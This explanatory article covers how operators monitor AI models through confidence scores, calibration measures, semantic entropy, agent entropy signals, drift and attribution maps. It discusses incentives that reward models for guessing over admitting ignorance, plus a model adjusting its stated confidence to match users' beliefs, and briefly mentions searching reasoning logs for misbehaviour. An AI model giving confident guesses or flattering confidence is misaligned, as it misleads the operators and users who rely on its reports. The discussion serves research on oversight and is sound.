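# What confidence scores, attribution maps and drift statistics can and cannot show about an AI model

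## Three signals operators read and what each is computed from

Operators are the people responsible for keeping a service that uses an AI model working, whether or not they built the model. They can rarely check every output, so they use observability signals, which are measurements taken from the running system to infer what it is doing. Three of these signals are specific to AI models. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely the model's output is to be right. An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. A drift statistic measures how far recent data differs from earlier data.

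Operators can monitor ordinary software without these three signals. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, advises that dashboards include some form of the "four golden signals": response time, traffic, errors and saturation (how close the machines are to full). These work well for a program that crashes, hangs or returns an error code when it breaks, but a model that gives a wrong answer does none of these things. If it calls a melanoma a harmless mole, it returns a valid class name in the usual fraction of a second, and the server records a success.

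Engineers call this a silent failure. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton wrote in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" on unexpected inputs instead of giving a warning. An engineer in the interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) complained of bugs that get past both tests and production systems "and just silently cause errors".

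Language models fail in the same way, but their errors are more fluently worded. Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, though no such policy existed, and a tribunal found the airline liable. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that no component compared the chatbot's statements with the actual fare rules, so nothing could set off an alarm. Bajaj classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent. That share is a rough indication at best, since a single author chose the incidents and counted the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI failure.

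### One photograph through a classifier

Consider a classifier that sorts photographs of skin marks into three classes: benign mole, melanoma and other cancer. (The numbers here are invented.) A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. The layers of the network turn the grid into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers by which the model represents that photograph internally. Training tends to give photographs of the same class similar embeddings, so it helps to think of an embedding as a position on a map, with one region for benign moles and another for melanomas. A final layer turns the embedding into one raw score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

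$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $e$ is about 2.718. If the scores are 4 for benign mole, 2 for melanoma and 1 for other cancer, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The last step is a decision rule, usually "take the most probable class", so the output is "benign mole" with a confidence of 84%.

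Softmax uses only the gaps between the scores. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 produce the same 84%, so any information in the overall level of the scores is lost. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so a model given a photograph of a shoe still divides all the probability among the three kinds of skin mark.

Widening the gaps between the scores does change the confidence. Doubling the original scores to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence in "benign mole" from 84% to 98%. The order of the classes stays the same, so a classifier that doubled its scores on every photograph would make the same decisions and the same mistakes with more confidence. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that confidence matches accuracy, and engineers check this match, called calibration, separately. In a calibrated model, for example, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right.

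Operators read the confidence score at the end of this chain, after softmax. They hope it separates outputs that are safe to act on from outputs that need a second look. A clinic could, for example, send every case scored under 90% to a dermatologist. This helps only if the model's errors tend to come with low confidence.

An attribution map starts from the score of one class and works back to the pixels, typically by estimating how much the score would change if each pixel changed. It is meant to show operators whether the model relied on sensible evidence. If the doctors who took the training photographs laid a ruler mostly beside marks that already worried them, the ruler would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. A map with its highest scores on the ruler should reveal the problem.

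A drift statistic needs many photographs. It uses a statistical test or a distance measure to compare recent photographs with a reference set that the operator keeps, perhaps from the month when the clinic tested the model. The comparison can use the pixels, the embeddings or the output probabilities. It should show the operator when the model receives data unlike the data it was tested on, and it can do so before anyone knows whether accuracy has fallen.

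It matters a lot where in the chain the operator takes a signal. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) includes a plot of embeddings for skin images in which some malignant lesions from a new image source lie deep inside the "benign" cluster. With an embedding like that, the later steps can all work as designed and still produce a wrong answer. The final layer computes a high score for "benign", and softmax turns it into a high probability. The confidence score cannot reveal the error because the model computes it from the misplaced embedding.

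A language model repeats the same steps for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. From the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax, and samples or selects the next token from the resulting probabilities. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right because the same answer can be worded in several ways. If a model assigns 45% to "Paris" and 45% to "It is Paris", it will name Paris at least nine times in ten. Operators can also ask the model to state its confidence, but the number it returns is itself generated text. Attribution for a language model scores the tokens of the prompt, and a drift statistic might compare the embeddings of this month's prompts with last month's.

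### Labels, and why they come late

A label is the correct answer for an input. Operators need indirect signals mainly because labels arrive late. If labels arrived at once, operators could count how often the model was right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait a "blind period". The paper puts it at days or weeks for card fraud, which comes to light when customers report charges they did not make, and months to years for insurance claims. Clinical outcomes can also take months to years.

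Some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats these as labels with an infinite delay and gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan applicant and so never learns whether that person would have repaid. In medicine, the model's advice can also change the outcome that would serve as its label, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes. If a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital and the staff step in, the patient may stay well and the prediction will look like a mistake. One team that spoke to Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* avoids this by making predictions for a slice of its traffic without acting on them. Other teams could not do the same because of regulation or business risk.

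*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how delayed labels affect an alarm on a mental-health classifier that handles 300 cases a day and gradually gets worse. The alarm goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, it goes off shortly after the decline begins, but with delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it doesn't go off within the simulated period.

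Confidence, attribution and drift can all be computed without labels, which explains much of their appeal but also limits what they can establish. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that an operator can observe drift in a model's outputs without labels, but that this drift does not by itself show that accuracy has fallen. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs have not drifted. For example, fraudsters can change their methods while keeping their purchases looking ordinary, so that the right answers change but the inputs do not. When Solozobov simulated this kind of change in a set of about 590,000 card transactions, the label-free monitors missed it.

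Stand-in labels can let operators check predictions sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions, though either model might be wrong.

### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

Operators detect a failure when they learn that something is wrong, and diagnose it when they find out why. Suppose the skin classifier's share of "melanoma" outputs halves in a week. The cause could be a new camera, a faulty resizing step, an edited decision threshold, or a public health campaign that brings in many people with harmless moles. In the last case nothing has failed, but the drift statistic may well be the same in all four.

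Operators seem to struggle most with diagnosis. Naveed and colleagues found that locating a cause among connected components was the challenge their sources reported most often, in 31 of the 94. They also found that tools now largely automate detection and alerting, while people still do much of the investigating by hand. One team in the study by Leest and colleagues spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change several stages upstream, where source data entered the system.

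Three durations describe how an incident went. The definitions here follow Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a study of incidents at Microsoft:

- Detection time runs from the start of the failure until someone or something notices it.
- Diagnosis time runs from that moment until the team knows the cause.
- Mitigation time runs from the start of the failure until its effects stop.

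If a fault begins at 9:00 on Monday, an operator notices it at 9:00 on Wednesday, the team finds the cause at 9:00 on Friday and a fix takes effect six hours later, then detection time is 48 hours, diagnosis time, counted from detection, is 48 hours, and mitigation time, counted from the start of the fault, is 102 hours. Mitigation can also come before diagnosis, as on-call engineers often go back to the previous version before they look for the cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers under time pressure favour quick remedies of this kind. The study also lists triage, a step between detection and diagnosis in which the incident goes to the team that should handle it, sometimes after several wrong guesses.

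An incident's starting point is the hard part to measure. Martin Check, a reliability manager at Microsoft Azure, counts from when customers first feel the effects, even if no monitor has detected a problem. After a silent failure, someone has to reconstruct that moment from records. Check reports in O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* that detection took ten times as long when customers found an outage as when monitoring did. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič uses simulation and statistical analysis to argue that mean recovery and mitigation times are poor tools for judging trends or making decisions. A shorter average after a team installs a new monitor is therefore weak evidence that the monitor helped.

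### Other signals in the same system

Confidence, attribution and drift are a small part of what an operator could monitor. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) sorts the options into five layers. The survey covers only five research papers, one for each layer, so it is more useful for classifying the options than for measuring which ones companies actually use.

| Layer | What it covers | Sisodia's example |
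|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Values inside the network, including embeddings | Probes that read out what a model represents about a text |
| Confidence and calibration | The model's own estimate of its uncertainty | Training a model to state accurate confidence |
| Behavioural monitoring | Written reasoning, tool calls and outputs | Searching reasoning logs for misbehaviour |
| Operational intelligence | Metrics, logs and traces, combined for operators | A test environment for AI agents that handle cloud incidents |
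| Infrastructure tracing | Processor timings, memory and traffic between machines | Following a request from the serving software down to the GPU |

Confidence scores have their own layer here, but the layer descriptions mention neither attribution maps nor drift statistics. Attribution probably belongs nearest the top row, because it usually draws on the model's internal calculations. Drift probably doesn't fit in a single layer, since embedding drift concerns model internals, output drift concerns behaviour, and input drift begins before the model runs. Naveed and colleagues instead divide the system by stage of processing, which suits drift better. They place input drift in data preparation, and put calibration, output drift and changes in attribution in the stage at which the model runs. None of their 94 sources monitored every stage.

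The gaps between layers can make a number hard to interpret. Sisodia gives the example of a low confidence score on a query. The query may be hard, or the machine may be short of memory and discarding stored intermediate results. An operator would have to compare the score with an infrastructure trace to tell which, and Sisodia found no existing system that connects the two.

There is also little evidence that any of this monitoring makes operators faster. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, nine report a test in live production, and two report a study with users. For each signal, we therefore need to find out what can be true of the model while the signal looks normal and what else the person reading it must know.

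## Confidence scores in GPT-4 and later language models

An operator who sends low-confidence answers for human review needs confidence scores that are calibrated and generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Scores can have either property without the other, so researchers measure them separately.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy. Researchers take answers whose labels they know, sort them into bins by confidence, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

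$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{conf}_b$ and $\text{acc}_b$ are the bin's average confidence and its accuracy. Take an invented model that answers 1,000 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.090 |
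| 75% | 300 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 55% | 100 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14, so the model's confidence runs 14 points ahead of its accuracy on average.

This model got 710 of the 1,000 questions right. Suppose another model gives the same answers but attaches a confidence of 71% to every one. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But the score is useless to an operator deciding which answers to accept, because any threshold accepts all of them or none.

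Researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 71% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as coin flipping. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.64, so an operator would prefer it despite its worse ECE.

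Its calibration is also easy to fix. Using those labels, an operator could treat "95%" as 80%, "75%" as 60% and "55%" as 50%, which would bring the ECE on these questions to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.64. This kind of relabelling cannot help the model that always gives the same number, because all its answers would still have the same score.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo and colleagues, made overconfidence a standard concern in 2017 by reporting it in the image classifiers of the time. The paper recommended correcting it with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single number before softmax. A number above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which class scores highest. An engineer needs labelled data to choose the number, and a number that suits one set of data may not suit another.

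### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and preferences. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration after each stage. Using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave each of the letters A, B, C and D, and plotted those probabilities against how often each letter was the right answer.

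The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007, which is close to perfect, and post-training raised it to 0.074. OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence much more than its accuracy.

An ECE of 0.074 is still fairly low, though the method probably makes both versions look better calibrated than they are. This is because it counts all four letters, and each wrong letter with a probability near zero adds a well-calibrated prediction to the average. On medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For the older GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

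Much of the damage makes sense once we look at what each stage of training rewards. Suppose that on some kind of question the answer is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, and that nothing in the question helps to tell them apart. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average penalty is

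$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The expected penalty is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.93 at $p = 0.95$, so overconfidence increases the penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model's probabilities for a large group of likely texts are too high or too low overall, rescaling them would lower the penalty, so a successfully pretrained model should have little of this error left.

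In the reinforcement learning used in post-training, the model instead receives a reward for each answer it produces. If answer A is right in 70% of cases and the model gives it with probability $p$, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, assuming that people prefer the right answer and that a preferred answer earns 1 and the other earns 0. This reward is highest at $p = 1$, so the best policy is to answer A every time, and the model's probabilities no longer reflect the 70% figure. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which keeps $p$ below 1. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the resulting overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates too heavily on the favoured answer.

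*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a cleaner test than the GPT-4 plots because it compares three versions of one small open model, Mistral-7B. The first had only pretraining. The second was also trained on example conversations, using the same kind of penalty as pretraining. The third was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the third was badly miscalibrated, as the argument predicts, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

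The chat format may be responsible for part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested chat models only in the chat format, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the first paper found that a model assigns higher confidence to an answer presented as its own output than to the same answer presented as the user's. Changing only how the prompt presents an answer may therefore change the score.

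Some of the lost calibration can be recovered without labels. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model, Gemma-3-12B, as a reference for adjusting the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and cut its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

### Three phrasings of "Paris"

The GPT-4 plots used questions with a one-letter answer, so there was only one probability to read. With a free-form answer, an operator has several numbers to choose from. Suppose a model gets the question "What is the capital of France?" and would produce these answers with these (invented) probabilities:

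- "Paris": 40%
- "It is Paris": 30%
- "The capital of France is Paris": 25%
- "Lyon": 5%

No whole answer has a probability above 40%. A threshold on whole-answer probability would send this question to a person even though the model puts 95% of its probability on the right city. The problem is worse for longer answers, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1.

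A token's probability depends on everything the model has already written. Once the model has written "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" may well have a probability of 99%. If a model starts a sentence with a false premise, it can also complete that sentence with very high token probabilities, so they don't show that the sentence is true.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), works with meanings instead. The operator samples several answers to the same question, uses a language model to group answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

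$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 if one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy over the four wordings above is 1.77 bits. The semantic entropy, which is calculated over the two meanings (Paris at 95% and Lyon at 5%), is 0.29 bits. A second model that gives 40% to Paris, 30% to Lyon, 25% to Marseille and 5% to Nice also has an entropy of 1.77 bits over its wordings. Its semantic entropy is 1.77 bits too, because each wording has a different meaning, so only semantic entropy distinguishes the two models.

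Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. If a model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia, all ten answers fall into one group and the semantic entropy is zero. Preference training may produce more cases like this, since it pushes probability towards a single answer, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that the preference-trained Mistral was miscalibrated over meanings. Semantic entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong, for example if the question is "Name a city in France". The operator also has to pay for several answers to each question.

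The remaining option is stated confidence. It covers the whole answer and does not require token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. Among the chat models of 2023, stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities, but it changes with the wording of the request. Scale AI, which evaluates models, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was underconfident on GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, and that changing the prompt changed its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes how training on human preferences can make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs.

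### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, connect overconfident answers to the way researchers score models. They begin with pretraining, which they argue would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their analysis implies that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its output would then no longer match the distribution of its training text, so it would not be calibrated in their sense. Good calibration after pretraining therefore implies many false answers.

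Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but often does not. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes this to benchmarks, most of which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines score this way. The other, WildBench, gives partial credit.

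Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the first model abstains and the second guesses, getting 8 right and 32 wrong. Under the usual scoring, the first model gets 60 and the second gets 68, so a developer who picks models by score will pick the one that guesses.

They propose telling the model in each question's instructions to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score of answering is

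$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ the deduction is 1 point and at $t = 0.9$ it is 9. (The paper prints 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3.) With a deduction of 3, the model that abstains still scores 60 and the guesser scores −28.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear whether it accounts for the overconfidence of real models. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and a survey of benchmarks, and do not train one model under each scoring rule to compare the results. The preference training that damaged GPT-4's calibration also need not involve a benchmark. And the argument explains why a model answers, but not why it gives a high number when asked for its confidence. A model could earn every point available for guessing and still state a confidence of 5%, since a benchmark that counts only right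 answers ignores that number.

Kalai and colleagues list some limits of their scheme. It treats all errors as equally bad, suits single factual questions better than a long biography with one false detail, and can't handle an answer that is wrong only because of something the user left unsaid. They also point out that a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises a model's expected score when the search finds nothing.

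The best evidence that rewards matter comes from a training experiment by Damani and colleagues (2025), which Sisodia summarises. They had the model state a confidence $q$ after its reasoning and gave it this reward, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward averages $p^2$. The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood accurately. Training with this reward cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, without a loss of accuracy. On maths problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Training with a reward for correctness alone made calibration worse than the starting model's on kinds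 of questions not seen in training. The experiment supports the broad claim that training produces the confidence it rewards, but not the specific claim about leaderboards.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has the longest run of comparable figures for newer models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name. It now has 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts. The model gives each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100%. The benchmark reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so large gaps count for more. (The invented model with an ECE of 0.14 would score about 14 on HLE's scale.) *TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses the same measure for 398 proof tasks in theoretical computer science.

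When Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came out, every model in its initial tests had a calibration error above 80 and an accuracy below 10%. The top entry on Scale Labs' HLE leaderboard now has a calibration error of 39 and an accuracy of 54.8%. The lowest calibration error is 20, for an entry with 46.5% accuracy.

Higher accuracy could explain that whole improvement. If a model stated 94% confidence for every answer, its error would fall from 86 to 39 as its accuracy rose from 8% to 55%, even though its confidence scores had not improved. The top entry's figures match this pattern. The entry with an error of 20 must be better calibrated than such a model, since its average confidence can be at most about 67%. Another entry has the same error as the leader, 39, with an accuracy of only 19.2%, so calibration does not depend on accuracy alone.

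Errors in the benchmark also affect these figures. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If the answer key is wrong, a model that is right and confident counts as wrong and overconfident. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check the questions and correct 1,143 of them, then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

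| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 48.2% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 66 | 38.2% | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 56 | 36.4% | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 73 | 29.0% | 63 |

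The error fell by 7 to 10 points for every model. On only the items whose question or answer the team had changed, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28. Zhai and colleagues used answers from several models as part of their evidence for corrections, so some of the gain may come from moving the answer key towards the answers models tend to give. All seven models are still far from calibrated. An operator who checks confidence against labels faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because mistakes in the labels will look like overconfidence in the model.

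### Stated confidence on longer tasks

A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers, which may make its confidence harder to calibrate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that a pretrained model is calibrated over the meanings of its answers when it can, in effect, predict the spread of those answers before it starts to write. If the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet done, it can't make this prediction and can be miscalibrated.

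*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six AI companies to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions they answered as agents, using tools over several steps. When the evidence was buried among other material, the models gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them (72%) with confidence above 80 and only 15 (9%) with confidence below 50. An operator who reviewed only the answers below 50 would have missed more than nine in ten of these errors. These figures do not show how likely a confident answer is to be wrong, which also depends on how many right answers had high confidence.

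Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model on much harder tasks. In August 2026 they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each with a stated probability of at least 50% that the model could settle it. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The team removed 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was unclear. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, and a proof checker confirmed each solution.

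| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems, for an ECE of 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, so the model ranked the problems fairly well even though it greatly overestimated its chances. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would do much better by choosing those 17 than by choosing at random, but the stated chances would lead them to expect about 13 solutions instead of four.

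There were only nine successes, and they were not all independent, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The AUROC could therefore easily be quite different on another hundred conjectures. The model also made these forecasts before trying the problems, whereas an operator usually has a confidence score for a finished answer.

### Entropy signals for agents

An agent that searches, runs code and calls other tools leaves a record of its steps, and an operator can compute a signal from that record without asking the model for a number. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, applies the entropy formula to several parts of it:

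- Action entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its steps over different types of action.
- Tool entropy does the same for the tools it calls.
- Trajectory entropy measures how much the whole sequence of steps varies between runs.
- Outcome entropy measures how much the results vary between runs.

Arigbabu also defines information gain as the drop in entropy over the possible answers from the start to the end of a run. The agent has to supply the probabilities for those answers, so the measure has the same calibration problems as stated confidence.

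Arigbabu tested the signals on 72 synthetic runs, in which four agent designs each did six tasks three times. The design that always answered directly had a trajectory entropy of zero and succeeded in 39% of runs. A design that planned before acting had an entropy of 1.80 bits and succeeded in 78%. A design with search and code tools had the highest entropy, 1.89 bits, and succeeded in 61%. Because Arigbabu built the traces to have known patterns, the runs can show whether the formulas respond to those patterns, but they cannot establish that entropy predicts failure in real agents.

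The test on real agents was much smaller. Two agents, built with different software, each wrote three study plans. All six runs succeeded, and both agents had an action entropy of 2.322 bits. Any record of five different steps that each occur once has this entropy, which is the base-2 logarithm of 5. The software recorded the same five planning steps for both agents, so the value reflects the format of the record and would have been the same whether the plans were good or bad.

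Arigbabu treats entropy as a reason to look at a run rather than as a grade. High entropy may mean that an agent is exploring a hard problem or going round in circles, and low entropy may mean that it has an efficient routine or is repeating one mistake. A sudden rise in tool entropy would be worth investigating on a task that normally needs one tool, but the operator has to know what is normal for that task.

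### Setting a confidence threshold

An operator choosing a threshold should start from costs. Suppose a human review costs \$5 and always finds the right answer, while a wrong answer that gets through costs \$100. Accepting an answer with probability $p$ of being right costs $100(1-p)$ dollars on average, which is less than \$5 only if $p$ is above 95%. If a wrong answer costs \$20 instead, the threshold is 75%.

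These thresholds apply to the real probability of being right, which may differ from the confidence score. The invented model at the start of this section was right on only 80% of the answers to which it gave 95% confidence. If an error costs \$100, accepting one of those answers costs \$20 on average, four times the price of a review, so the operator should review everything. If an error costs \$20, accepting one costs \$4 on average, which is less than a review. The model was right on only 60% of its answers at 75% confidence. Accepting one of those costs \$8 on average at \$20 per error, so the operator should review them even though they meet the nominal threshold.

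The base rate, meaning the share of all answers that are right, can change the result just as much. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If 80% of all answers are right, about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If harder questions arrive and only 30% of all answers are right, about 44% of the accepted answers are wrong, even if the threshold still accepts the same 90% and 30%. The operator may not notice this from the average confidence, which can stay level while accuracy falls on changed data.

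Calibration also varies by task. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on grade-school maths, and models are heavily overconfident on HLE, so an operator who serves both easy and hard requests may need a separate threshold for each. To set a threshold, the operator needs labelled answers from the actual task. With 100 labelled answers near the threshold and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, which is wide if the operator's costs require a threshold of exactly 95%.

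The operator also has to know when the model changes. Further post-training can change the model's confidence without changing its accuracy, as it did for GPT-4, and so can a new prompt. A test that tracks only accuracy would miss this. An operator who gets the model from another company may not hear about every change, so repeating the labelled check on a schedule, as well as after each announced update, is safer. Even with the same model and prompt, a fault in the software that runs the model can corrupt its token probabilities, as happened with Anthropic's Claude.

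## Attribution maps on X-ray classifiers that used the wrong evidence

A confidence score does not show what evidence the model used. A chest X-ray classifier might give a 99% probability of COVID-19 because of cloudy patches in the lungs, or because of the style of the letter "R" that a technician placed in the corner to mark the patient's right side. Operators use attribution maps (often called saliency maps or heat maps when the input is an image) to tell these cases apart, but the map also depends on how the software computes it.

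### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Most attribution maps start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A method called gradient times input multiplies that rate by the input's value. If a model computes $3x_1 + 2x_2$, the results are $3x_1$ and $2x_2$, which are exactly what each input adds to the score. Deep networks are harder to explain because their scores level off. Once a lung is cloudy enough to bring the classifier's score near its maximum, a little more cloudiness barely changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero even though the cloudiness produced the high score.

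Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a way round this, called integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The user picks a baseline, an input that should carry no information, such as an all-black image. The software then blends gradually from the baseline to the real image and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

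Here $f$ is the model's score, $x$ is the image, $x'$ is the baseline, $i$ picks out one pixel, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all image). In practice the software averages the gradient over many evenly spaced blends, and *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* (2026) notes that such methods take much longer than gradient times input. The benefit is completeness, which means that the pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline.

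A two-input example shows how much the baseline matters. An invented model multiplies its inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$, and outputs 1 at the point (1, 1). The gradient for each input is the value of the other, so gradient times input gives each a score of 1. For integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0), the points between the baseline and the input are $(\alpha, \alpha)$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. The gradient for each input is $\alpha$, which averages 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. From a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ doesn't change, so its score is 0 whatever its gradient is, while $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 1, so its score is 1.

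| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

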